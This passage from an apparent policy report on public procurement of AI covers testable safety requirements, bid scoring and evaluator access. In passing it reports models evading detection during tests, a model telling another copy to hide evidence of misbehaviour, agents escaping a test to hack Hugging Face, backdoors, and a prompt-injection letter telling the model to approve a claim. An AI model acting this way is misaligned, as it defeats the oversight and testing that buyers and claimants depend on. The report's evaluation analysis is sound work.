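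Evaluation could take up a large part of a product's life. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but the system didn't receive its C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. This is a single case from the scheme's last years, but new versions were enough of a problem that the National Computer Security Center ran a separate programme, set out in its *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*, to keep ratings valid when manufacturers revised their products.

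The requirements also became outdated. Schaefer's retrospective on the criteria, *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, notes that the classes were written explicitly for standalone computers, but offices then networked their machines. Lipner describes a naval experiment in which a message system built on the model behind the higher classes proved almost unusable. Commercial customers never adopted the mandatory controls that the criteria's drafters had expected them to want.

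Other countries set up their own schemes, so manufacturers had to go through evaluation twice. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s and at first kept its heavy documentation. People who searched commercial products for security flaws soon showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems wasn't worth the cost, and limited itself to testing specific features.

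Lipner thinks the harm probably outweighed the good, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. He credits the Orange Book with raising manufacturers' awareness of security, but leaves open whether they would have added the C2 features anyway. This is only one scheme, and it evaluated products for the whole government rather than bids for one contract, but it gives some support to both sides. Manufacturers met the early requirement when it was modest and agencies had to buy products that met it. The ambitious classes failed because they rested on a guess about what customers would want. Keeping requirements general can also cause disputes, since the evaluators' freedom to interpret the book was one of the things manufacturers resented most.

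### How quickly an AI threshold ages

An AI test can look out of date within a year, whereas the Orange Book took about a decade. In November 2023 Rein, Hou and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same fields answered 65 per cent correctly, while the best system based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, managed 39 per cent. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that OpenAI's new model, o1, scored about 78 per cent, against about 70 per cent for experts the company had recruited. The results are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI used a smaller selection of the questions. Even so, if a contract had used expert-level scores as a warning threshold on the assumption that they were far off, a model would have reached that threshold in ten months.

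Tests can also contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors. Among the virology questions examined, the share was 57 per cent. A contract that names one fixed version of a test can tie both sides to such errors.

A benefits agency would have no reason to use GPQA, which measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, but tests of dangerous capabilities can become outdated in the same way. Suppose a contract signed in July 2025 required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 20 per cent on a test of hacking skill. If scores then rose quickly, the clause would soon apply to every leading model and would not help the agency identify the more dangerous ones. By contrast, a minimum score for good behaviour that only the best system meets today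 may be far too low for next year's systems. Developers can also train their models on published test questions, which raises scores without making the systems safer.

Thresholds based on the agency's own task should last longer than thresholds based on what current models can do. For example, the acceptable rate of wrongly refused benefit claims depends on the law and on the harm to claimants, and neither changes when a new model comes out.

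### Fixing the rights and leaving the tests open

The agency can fix its rights before the tender and leave the tests open to change. The tender would give the agency the right to test each version, receive notice of changes, suspend the system, and end the contract and take its data. It would also include a first set of tests and a method for replacing them, which bidders would have to accept and price.

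The method has to say who may change a test, how often, and who pays. For example, the tender might let the agency replace tests twice a year, after giving the supplier 30 days to comment, and require each new test to relate to a risk named in the specification. The bid price might cover up to 200 hours a year of the supplier's work on new tests, with further hours charged at published day rates. An expert accepted by both sides could settle disputes about whether a test is fair. The agency could suspend the system during a dispute, so the supplier would gain nothing by dragging it out.

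Thresholds can also be relative. The agency could require a new version to do no worse than the one it replaces on the current tests, and no worse than trained caseworkers on a sample of real files. With either rule, the agency doesn't have to guess a number two years in advance. But small declines within the margin of error can add up over many versions, so the agency should also keep a fixed limit on the most serious mistakes.

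The figures from the three-bidder example give a rough idea of when this flexibility is worth paying for. The agency gained £4 million from a testing clause in the tender and £2 million from one it requested after the award. Suppose the tender names a specific test, which turns out to be the wrong one. The agency has paid £2 million for a useless test and must pay another £4 million for the right one, which is worth £6 million, so it gains nothing. On these figures, naming the test in the tender is better than waiting only if the test is more likely than not to be the right one when the agency needs it.

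If the agency reserves the right to choose the test later, it avoids the risk of naming the wrong one now, but bidders will charge extra for the uncertainty. If p is the probability that the named test will be wrong, naming it gains £4(1 − p) million on average, while reserving the right gains £4 million minus the extra charge. Reserving the right is therefore the best choice if the extra charge is below both £4p million and £2 million. The charge must be below £1 million if p is one in four, and below £2 million if p is three in four.

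| Term | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human override and forbidden uses | Fix in the tender | They follow from law and policy, which change more slowly than models |
| Evaluation access to every version | Fix in the tender as a mandatory requirement | Suppliers' costs differ widely, and the right stays useful when tests change |
| Notice of model changes | Fix in the tender | An integrator needs time to get the same promise from the developer |
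| Power to suspend the system | Fix in the tender | The supplier has most reason to resist when the agency needs it |
| Export of data and help with leaving | Fix in the tender | It lowers the switching cost, so a chosen supplier has little reason to offer it |
| Method and budget for changing tests | Fix in the tender | Bidders can price a limited duty but not an unlimited one |
| First tests and pass marks | Discuss drafts with suppliers, then fix in the tender | Every bidder needs the same basis for comparison |
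| Log formats and screen design | Let bidders propose them, and settle them before signature | Several designs may work, and a detailed rule could favour the incumbent |
| Later tests and pass marks | Update during the contract by the agreed method | New versions bring new risks, and old tests stop separating good systems from bad |

A buyer who puts everything in the left-hand column into the tender still asks a lot of suppliers. Under the Bulow and Klemperer result, a buyer with only two likely bidders should check that each mandatory right is worth more than the competition the buyer might lose by requiring it. Access and suspension rights are probably worth requiring for a system that affects people's income, but may not be for software that drafts meeting notes.

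### Where this approach fails

A right to test a supplier's system is of little use to an agency that has no one to do the testing. Staff in many of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied would probably struggle to design good tests. An agency like this may do better with a few fixed tests that an outside body has already run, even if those tests are somewhat out of date. It could also share testers with other buyers, but it would need to arrange this before the tender, because bidders will want to know who will handle their model.

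The approach also does little to help the agency choose between suppliers on safety. Two companies can accept identical terms for access and suspension and still offer systems with very different error rates. If the agency leaves all of its thresholds open, it may pick the more dangerous system and discover this only when it uses its rights, after it has started to depend on the supplier. The first tests therefore have to be good enough to affect the award, even though the agency knows least about the systems at that point.

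An agreed method can shift the hold-up problem to disputes about what the method covers. A supplier that cannot refuse testing might still argue that a new test falls outside the named risks, or that its 200 hours have run out. Keeping more freedom to change the tests helps the agency keep them current, but makes disputes like those over the Orange Book more likely. An independent expert helps settle such disputes, but most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have worked for a developer or hope to.

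Small companies may find the method harder to accept than large ones. A frontier developer can handle an unexpected month of testing, while a company with 20 staff might have to stop work on its product. If the agency wants small companies to bid, it should set lower limits on their duties and pay for more of the testing.

The rights can become outdated too. A right to notice of each "new version" depends on the developer releasing distinct versions, just as the Orange Book was written for standalone computers. If a supplier changes its model a little every day, or routes each file to whichever of several models is cheapest that hour, it could argue that it never released a new version. A clause that covers any change likely to alter the system's recommendations would be harder to evade, but the buyer and supplier would have to agree on which changes count.

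## Writing safety requirements that decide who wins

The benefits agency has to write all of this down before it invites bids, including what counts as a new version. Suppose its first draft reads "the system must be safe and unbiased". Every bidder will agree to that, so it excludes nobody. It would also be hard to enforce, because the agency and the supplier could argue indefinitely about what it means.

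### Making "safe and unbiased" testable

The drafters should start with how the software will be used and what harm it could do, since "safe" depends on both. The main harm here is that the software recommends refusing people who are entitled to the benefit, perhaps more often in some groups than in others, and busy caseworkers follow its recommendations.

The description has to cover everything the software does with a claim. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a welfare case-management system that did not go through the extra checks for AI because its buyers had not expected it to contain any. It turned out to have an AI component that set the order in which caseworkers saw claims. The agency can guard against this by making bidders list every AI function in their products, including any it did not ask for.

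Next, the drafters have to say how the system must behave. The agency should limit wrong refusals specifically, as well as the difference in wrong refusals between groups, because a system can meet a minimum accuracy for every group and still treat groups unequally. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 claims from each of two groups, so that it is 95 per cent accurate for both. In one group, 40 of the mistakes are wrong refusals and 10 are wrong approvals. In the other, the numbers are reversed. Zick and colleagues give a similar example about predicting reoffending.

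The agency also has to decide what counts as the right answer. If it uses its own past decisions, a system that repeats the agency's mistakes will score well. Zick and colleagues point to a parallel in health care, where a system can accurately predict how much treatment people will use and still underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting it. Experienced caseworkers should decide the test files again without seeing the original outcomes.

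The number of files tested also affects which systems pass. Suppose the tender allows a gap of at most 1 percentage point between any two groups, and a system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of valid claims in both. If the agency tests 100 valid claims from each group, this system will fail by chance more than 40 per cent of the time. With 1,200 from each, it will fail about 7 per cent of the time. A system that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of the other will still pass this larger test about 8 per cent of the time. Comparing more groups produces more failures by chance, so the agency should keep some fresh files for a retest.

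A bidder might still meet the wording of a requirement without meeting its purpose. Zick and colleagues had a Harvard research lab look for ways to do this with procurement guidelines from the World Economic Forum, and most of the tricks it found were narrow or overly literal readings. The agency can try the same exercise on its own draft. For example, a system could meet a limit on wrong refusals by recommending approval of every claim, or avoid both wrong refusals and wrong approvals by referring every file to a caseworker. So the requirement also needs a limit on wrong approvals and a minimum share of files on which the system recommends approval or refusal.

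Finally, the drafters have to say what happens when the model changes. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template that public buyers can attach to their contracts. It requires a new assessment after a "Substantial Modification", which is broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. But a supplier may not know whether a change affects compliance until someone tests it.

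A measured trigger would be harder to dispute. For example, the agency could run the same 1,000 files through the system every week and repeat the full test if more than five recommendations change. Some models give slightly different answers to the same file, so the agency would first have to measure this normal variation and set the trigger above it. It should also retest when the claims change, for instance after a reform of the benefit, because a model can get worse on unfamiliar files even if nobody has changed the model.

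The vague sentence has now become something like this:

> On the agency's test files, the system must:
>
> - recommend refusing no more than 3 per cent of valid claims, with a gap of no more than 1 percentage point between any two of the listed groups;
> - recommend approving no more than 5 per cent of invalid claims; and
> - make a recommendation on at least 80 per cent of files.
>
> The agency runs the test on files that no bidder has seen, including at least 1,200 valid claims from each group. Before the test, experienced caseworkers decide these files afresh. The agency repeats the test before caseworkers use a changed version of the system, and whenever a weekly check result exceeds its limit. If a changed version fails, the supplier restores the previous one at its own expense.

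The percentages are only illustrations. A real agency would base them on how often its own caseworkers make each mistake and what each mistake does to a claimant. If it doesn't have 1,200 recent files from a small group, it would do better to allow a wider gap for that group and have someone read every wrong refusal than to publish a limit it cannot measure.

Other vague words need the same treatment. For "transparent", Abbasi and colleagues suggest stating what the system must explain, to whom, and at what stage.

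### Deciding what kind of requirement each item is

The agency now has to sort these items into mandatory requirements, award criteria and contract terms. An item should be mandatory if the agency would rather have no system than one without it, and if bidders can show before the award that they meet it. The limit on wrong refusals probably qualifies. Award criteria suit qualities where more is better and bids are likely to differ, such as how clearly the system explains a recommendation. Promises about the future, such as repeating the test after a change, have to be contract terms, but the agency should still publish them with the tender so that every bidder includes them in its price.

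An agency can address the same safety concern in its minimum requirements, its scoring criteria and the contract. For example, it could exclude any bid whose system refuses more than 3 per cent of valid claims, award points for lower rates, and require the supplier to stay within the limit for the life of the contract.

Some requirements can only be tested once the system is in place. Abbasi and colleagues warn that a supplier may technically provide human oversight that is unusable in practice because the screen is confusing or staff have too little time. They recommend testing the oversight with real users in realistic scenarios before accepting the system. The agency could mix 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into a day's files and accept the system only if caseworkers catch at least 45. Because the result depends partly on the caseworkers, the contract should also say who trains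 them and how many files they handle in a day.

### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose the agency sets no mandatory safety limits and awards points for safety instead. It gives up to 60 points for price, 10 for safety and 30 for other quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and every other bid gets 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. Bid X costs £8 million and scores 2 out of 10 on safety. Bid Y costs £10 million and scores 9. Both get 20 points for other quality.

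| Rule | Bid X | Bid Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 60, safety 10, other quality 30 | 60 + 2 + 20 = 82 | 48 + 9 + 20 = 77 | X |
| The same weights, with a safety pass mark of 6 | Excluded | Passes | Y |
| Price 45, safety 25, other quality 30 | 45 + 5 + 20 = 70 | 36 + 22.5 + 20 = 78.5 | Y |

Under the first set of weights, Y would have had to bid below about £9.06 million to win. The agency has in effect valued the difference between a 2 and a 9 on safety at little more than £1 million, probably without meaning to. Under the weights in the last row, Y wins at any price below about £13.1 million, so the same difference is worth about £5.1 million. The agency can do this calculation with invented bids before it publishes the weights. In this example, moving six points from price to safety would have been enough to change the winner.

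Even when safety carries more weight, a bidder can make up for poor safety with a low price. If X cut its bid to £6 million, it would win by 70 to 69.5 even if safety were worth 25 points. A lower price would not help X meet a pass mark for safety.

A pass mark is therefore better when no saving would justify buying a system below a certain level of safety. That is likely when the harm falls on people who don't share in the saving, such as claimants who lose their income because they are wrongly refused. A heavier weight makes more sense when every improvement is worth something and no particular level is an obvious minimum, or when the agency expects only two or three bidders and can't risk excluding one over a narrow failure.

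With a pass mark, the difference between a 5 and a 6 could decide a £10 million contract. If assessors score safety by impression, that difference may depend on who reads the bid. The agency should therefore base the scores on results. For example, a 2 could mean that the bidder supplied only its own figures, a 6 that the system met the limits on the agency's test files, and a 9 that it made no more than half the permitted mistakes.

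A bidder also has little reason to do better than the pass mark if safety earns few points beyond it. Under the first set of weights, an £8 million bid that scored only the required 6 for safety would beat Y by 86 to 77. If 6 is good enough, the agency has saved £2 million. If the agency doubts that, it can keep the pass mark and also give safety more weight.

An excluded bid can still affect the result through its price. Suppose a third bid, Z, costs £12 million and scores 10 on safety and 28 for other quality. If the agency excludes X but still uses X's £8 million as the lowest price, Z beats Y by 78 to 77 under the first set of weights. If it uses Y's £10 million instead, Y beats Z by 89 to 88. The tender should state that the agency will remove failed bids before calculating price points.

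### Why a vendor's own account is not enough

A score of 9 means little if it is based on what the bidder wrote about itself. Kuehnert and colleagues studied the 39 AI FactSheets, all submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in total, and attended meetings of the coalition behind the form.

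Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on evaluation. The results vendors did give were often hard to use. One vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy in "internal testing" without describing the test, and another answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing reports. No vendor reported results on a public dataset that a buyer could use for comparison. Answers about training data were similarly hard to use. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed.

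Fear of competitors was only part of the reason. Vendors also treated the forms partly as advertising, because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. The coalition mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. Many officials wanted to use the forms to judge quality, but one told the researchers that she cared less about how a product worked than whether it solved the problem.

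These vendors volunteered for a transparency scheme, so others may disclose even less. However, the rubric's designers did not write it for this form, and the researchers had to decide which answers to score under each heading. The study provides no direct evidence about compulsory or confidential forms.

That gap matters because Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, recommend that states make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing AI contracts. Vendors would probably fill in more of the form if it were compulsory. But they would still want to look good, and an integrator that knows little about the underlying model would still have little to report. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest using the forms to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests to assess quality. This seems safer until someone has studied a compulsory form.

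A specification should therefore ask for results in a form that someone else can check. For each claim about performance, the bidder should state:

- which version of the product and of the underlying model it tested;
- how many files it used, where they came from, and who decided the right answers;
- how many mistakes of each kind the system made, in total and for each group; and
- who ran the test, and what went wrong that the bidder has not yet fixed.

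Each bidder should submit its system's recommendations on a sample of the agency's own files, with personal details removed, so that the agency can calculate the results itself.

The tender also needs a rule for missing answers. Bidders could mark genuine trade secrets as confidential, but an answer that says only "proprietary" would score zero. An integrator that does not know how the developer trained the model should say so and offer more test results on its own product. Those results would show how often the system wrongly refuses claims, whatever data the developer used, but they could miss rare failures and would not show whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

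Someone still has to judge the evidence. Zick and colleagues argue that checklists work as reminders for experts but do not turn a generalist official into an expert. In their example, a vendor selling a system for prioritising vaccines reports the age, sex, race and insurance of the patients in its data. A generalist might be satisfied, while an expert would ask how many of the patients had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. An agency without an expert should borrow one before it writes the scoring guide, because an expert who arrives after the bids can only apply the guide already published.

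### Ready-made texts

The agency can start from an existing standard for buying AI. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association that writes technical standards, published IEEE 3119-2025 in May 2025, and it is still the active version. The standard is 177 pages long, costs $172 and sets out steps for defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating vendors and products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. It will help a purchasing team that does not know where to begin, but because it covers only process, a benefits agency would still have to decide how many wrong refusals to tolerate.

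The Commission's clauses are closer to a finished contract. The current version for high-risk systems dates from February 2025, and the Commission's page on the *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a lighter version for other systems and a commentary. The clauses are voluntary and do not represent the Commission's official position. They require the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the annex for the required accuracy contains only an instruction to describe it there. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critique by a procurement-law scholar, calls the article on accuracy and security "an empty shell".

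That criticism is fair, although no general template could contain the right number for every system. A less obvious weakness is that the clauses leave much to the supplier, which carries out the conformity assessment itself and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The buyer may audit the supplier, but only after choosing it. So if a buyer leaves the annexes blank until after the award, it gets promises that bidders did not have to compete on.

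Unlike these texts, the American memorandum on buying AI binds most federal agencies. When practicable, agencies must state in the tender whether a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely during the contract, and for such uses they must tell vendors what documentation to provide. The Office of Management and Budget also encourages agencies to describe the results they want and let vendors propose how to achieve them. This approach suits a requirement based on error rates, though the memorandum doesn't set any error rates itself.

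Government policy on buying AI can change quickly. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) gave agencies until December 2024 to bring existing contracts for AI that affected rights or safety into line with its rules. About six months after it appeared, the next administration replaced it with a memorandum that sets no such deadline. An agency that wants a requirement to last should write it out in full in its own specification instead of referring to "current government policy".

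British guidance covers how buyers should prepare but leaves the requirements to them. According to the Crown Commercial Service, now the Government Commercial Agency, the main text is the government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*. Under these guidelines, buyers should find the right expertise, assess their data and consider the system's likely impact before the tender. The UK government's *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, a separate policy note for central government, covers services that may turn out to involve AI. Buyers "may wish to" make suppliers declare any AI, but they don't have to. Such a declaration would have helped with the hidden component in the welfare system.

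| Text | Status | What it asks of the buyer before the tender | What the buyer still has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Voluntary standard | Define the problem and prepare the tender by set steps | The requirements and limits for its own system |
| European Commission clauses, February 2025 | Voluntary template | Nothing by a set date, but the annexes should be complete by then | Accuracy levels, and most measures for oversight and security |
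| Office of Management and Budget memorandum, April 2025 | Binding on most federal agencies | List risks, judge whether the use is high-impact, and tell vendors | Performance standards and test data |
| British guidelines and policy note | Advice | Find expertise, and assess data and impact | Nearly all safety requirements |

A British agency could combine these texts by attaching the Commission's clauses to its tender, putting the limits on wrong refusals in the accuracy annex, and adding the American rule that vendors may not see the test data. It would have to adapt the clauses to British law and replace the supplier's self-assessment with a test that the agency runs.

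## Securing access for safety evaluation

The access the agency needs to run its own test depends on the safety question. An ordinary account is enough to count the requests the model wrongly refuses. Finding out whether the model could help an intruder break into the claims database takes more access, because the model's safeguards would block those questions from an ordinary account.

### What a tester can learn at each level

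In 2024 Stephen Casper and others argued that testers cannot audit a model rigorously with only black-box access, which lets them send it inputs and read its outputs but nothing more. Such testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and they may miss backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument and lists the kinds of access a developer could give. Casper is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check on his earlier claim. It reviews research and company practice rather than reporting experiments, and it covers dangers such as cyberattacks rather than public services.

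The lowest level of access is ordinary use, where the tester has the same account as any customer. This costs the supplier almost nothing and is enough to measure common mistakes on the agency's own files. Rare mistakes are harder to find. Suppose the system invents a reason for refusal in one file out of 10,000. The agency would have to test about 30,000 files for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, which would take 60 days with an account that allows 500 files a day.

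Higher limits solve this problem. Logs help the agency find the cause of a mistake because they can record which version of the model handled a file, what instructions the integrator's software sent with it, and which documents the system retrieved. The supplier has to pay for the extra computing that higher limits allow, and the logs may reveal instructions it regards as a trade secret.

Safeguards can hide what a model can do. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters over inputs and outputs. A tester whose request is refused cannot tell whether the model could have done the task. With a version that has no safeguards, she can measure what an attacker would gain by getting past them. But a malicious tester could use that version to plan an attack, and a leaked list of successful bypasses would help other people do the same.

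Internal documents and staff can reveal problems that a tester's own tests missed. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used such evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic. METR had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. A developer that grants this kind of access gives up staff time and some commercial secrets, and the tester's findings may embarrass it.

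These records also matter because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) warned that if future models show fewer such problems, they may simply have become better at evading detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out.

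Model internals are the numbers a model has learned and the ones it computes while handling an input. Even limited access to them can save a lot of work. If a model recommends refusal in two out of every 1,000 runs on the same file, a tester who sees only the outputs needs thousands of runs to measure that rate. A tester who sees the probability of each possible answer can read the rate from one run, at least when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first. With full access, testers can look for internal signs of deception or retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden behaviour.

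A model's internals are also its developer's most sensitive asset. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's design from its output probabilities alone. A developer can reduce the risk by having testers work on its premises or through an interface that never releases the model.

These levels of access have no settled names. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access to some of a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an organisation that holds the logs and prompts of someone else's model but none of its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for logs, documents and model versions without safeguards. A supplier that promised "grey-box access" could therefore hand over its logs and nothing else, so the specification should list each item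 of access required.

Charnock and colleagues would set the level of access mainly by the model, with deeper access for larger jumps in capability. A buyer also has to consider what the model will be used for, since an old, weak model may be used to decide who gets benefits and the most capable one to draft meeting notes. The matches below are judgements, because no standard sets them.

| Access | Public purchases that justify it | Who is best placed to use it |
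|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | All of them | The buying agency |
| Higher limits and logs | Systems that affect people's income, health or liberty | The agency, or a firm it hires |
| Safeguards switched off | Systems with access to sensitive networks, and tools for finding security flaws | A government institute with secure premises |
| Internal documents and staff | Large contracts for systems that act without approval | An institute or an independent evaluator |
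| Model internals | Defence, intelligence and the control of critical infrastructure | An institute or a specialist firm, on the developer's premises |

### Who tests, and when

The agency knows the task and has the files, so it should test the AI system on everyday work itself or hire someone to do so under its direction. It should not hold a frontier model without safeguards, because few agencies could keep one secure. An independent firm can supply missing skills, provided the agency chooses and pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. An agency could put the same rule in its tender, although few firms would qualify.

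Every bidder should have to promise access for safety evaluation as a condition of bidding, but only shortlisted bidders should have to provide any of it before the award. The agency can then run its files through their systems while a poor result can still change which bidder wins. Before deployment, the agency should test the chosen system with its own records and caseworkers, using whatever deeper access the purchase justifies. After each model change, it should repeat the tests whose results the change could affect.

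Testers also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

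An agency can retest an updated system faster than it tested the original, because it has already built the test. But it needs the old version to stay in service until the retest is finished. If the developer withdraws the old version on the day it releases the new one, the agency must use an untested system or none. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* advises buyers to ask in the tender for version pinning, which keeps a customer on a fixed version, and for emergency rollback.

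### Confidentiality, publication and failed tests

Suppliers will reasonably ask testers to sign confidentiality agreements. They can also limit leaks by issuing accounts that expire, recording which files testers open, and showing the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. The agency should make sure its testers can still report all relevant information to the officials who decide on the purchase and to any other public body that uses the same system.

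A supplier that can veto publication can hide a bad result. Anthropic requires evaluators with the least access to get its permission before publishing, but does not require this of METR, which has the most access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of the model's design, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

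When buying an AI system, an agency could let the supplier remove trade secrets, but not test scores, from the published evaluation. It could also let the supplier delay publication by 30 days while the supplier fixes a security flaw. The delay should apply only to publication, so that the agency can still refuse or suspend the system immediately.

The tender should also limit the number of retests, because a poor system will pass eventually if the supplier can keep trying. In the test from the earlier example, a system that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of one group and 2 per cent of another has about an 8 per cent chance of passing. With five attempts on fresh files, the chance rises to 34 per cent. But a fair system fails about 7 per cent of the time, so banning retests would be harsh. The agency could allow one retest and judge the old and new files together. The unfair system would then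 pass about 9 per cent of the time, and the fair one would fail no more than about 1 per cent.

The supplier needs to agree in advance to the consequences of failing a safety test. If the system fails before the award, the agency excludes the bid. If it fails before deployment, the agency refuses to accept it, and the contract should let the agency leave without paying if the supplier can't fix the fault by a set date. If a changed model fails, the old version stays in place, and if the supplier can't provide that version, the agency may have to suspend the service. The agency should treat refused access as a failed test, because otherwise a supplier that expects a bad result would do better to withhold the system.

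### Access that depends on goodwill

Governments and independent evaluators already test frontier models, often before release, under arrangements that developers join voluntarily. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this year. Its name now includes "Super Intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with reduced or no safeguards,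 and the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The framework covers only models whose hacking capabilities exceed a threshold that officials set through a classified process. Section 3(c) bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. The order does not cover testing as a condition of purchase. It probably does not stop an agency from demanding access as a customer, because a developer that refused could still sell the model to everyone else, but the agency would have to rely on purchasing law for its authority.

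The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for agencies to refer bidders to the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies not briefed on the framework will stay out of it. TechTarget points out that nobody yet knows whether the review will remain voluntary in practice for companies bidding for government contracts.

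Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and the government has separate memoranda with developers. The institute can lose access for reasons unrelated to Britain. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then dropped the request. British departments waiting for the institute's results could have done nothing about the request.

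In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, then asked ministers in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

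Anthropic has since given six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assessment, the assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

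OpenAI has kept more control. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from one assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomes the scheme and thinks the assessors are good, also concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the scheme falls short of the September promise.

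This kind of access also has practical limits. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered far worse than a human researcher's.

| Arrangement | Does a purchase depend on it? | What happens if a developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
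| Commerce Department agreements | Not under the terms that NIST has announced | The centre loses early access and can test only what is on sale |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | The order sets no penalty, and agencies can still buy the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | No general British purchasing rule appears to require its test | The institute loses early access, and departments can still buy the model |
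| Embedded evaluators | No public purchase appears to | The evaluators lose their inside view, and existing contracts continue |

A developer that withdrew would risk bad publicity and perhaps new legislation, but it would not risk losing government sales. An agency that needs test results should therefore require access for testing in its own contract.

### Why a tested model can still fail at its job

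Even a model that passes all of these tests may be unsuitable for the benefits agency, because government institutes mostly test for threats to national security, while the agency worries about wrongly refusing claims. Raconteur warns buyers that the British institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation, and that it focuses on security rather than bias.

The integrator's choices about instructions, connections to records and what the model may do without approval can also create dangers that general tests did not cover. For example, a claimant could send a letter containing tiny text that tells the model to approve the claim. Whether this works depends partly on how the integrator's software separates documents from instructions. If the system can also change payment records, the agency could lose money before a caseworker sees the file. Charnock and colleagues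 note that the software around a model can significantly affect performance even when the model stays the same. They also warn that a developer may alter a model between testing and release, so the agency has to check which version the institute tested.

Deployment tests have the opposite weakness. The model could process 30,000 claims without a mistake, and the agency would still learn nothing about whether an intruder could use it to attack the agency's network.

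### When the supplier does not control the model

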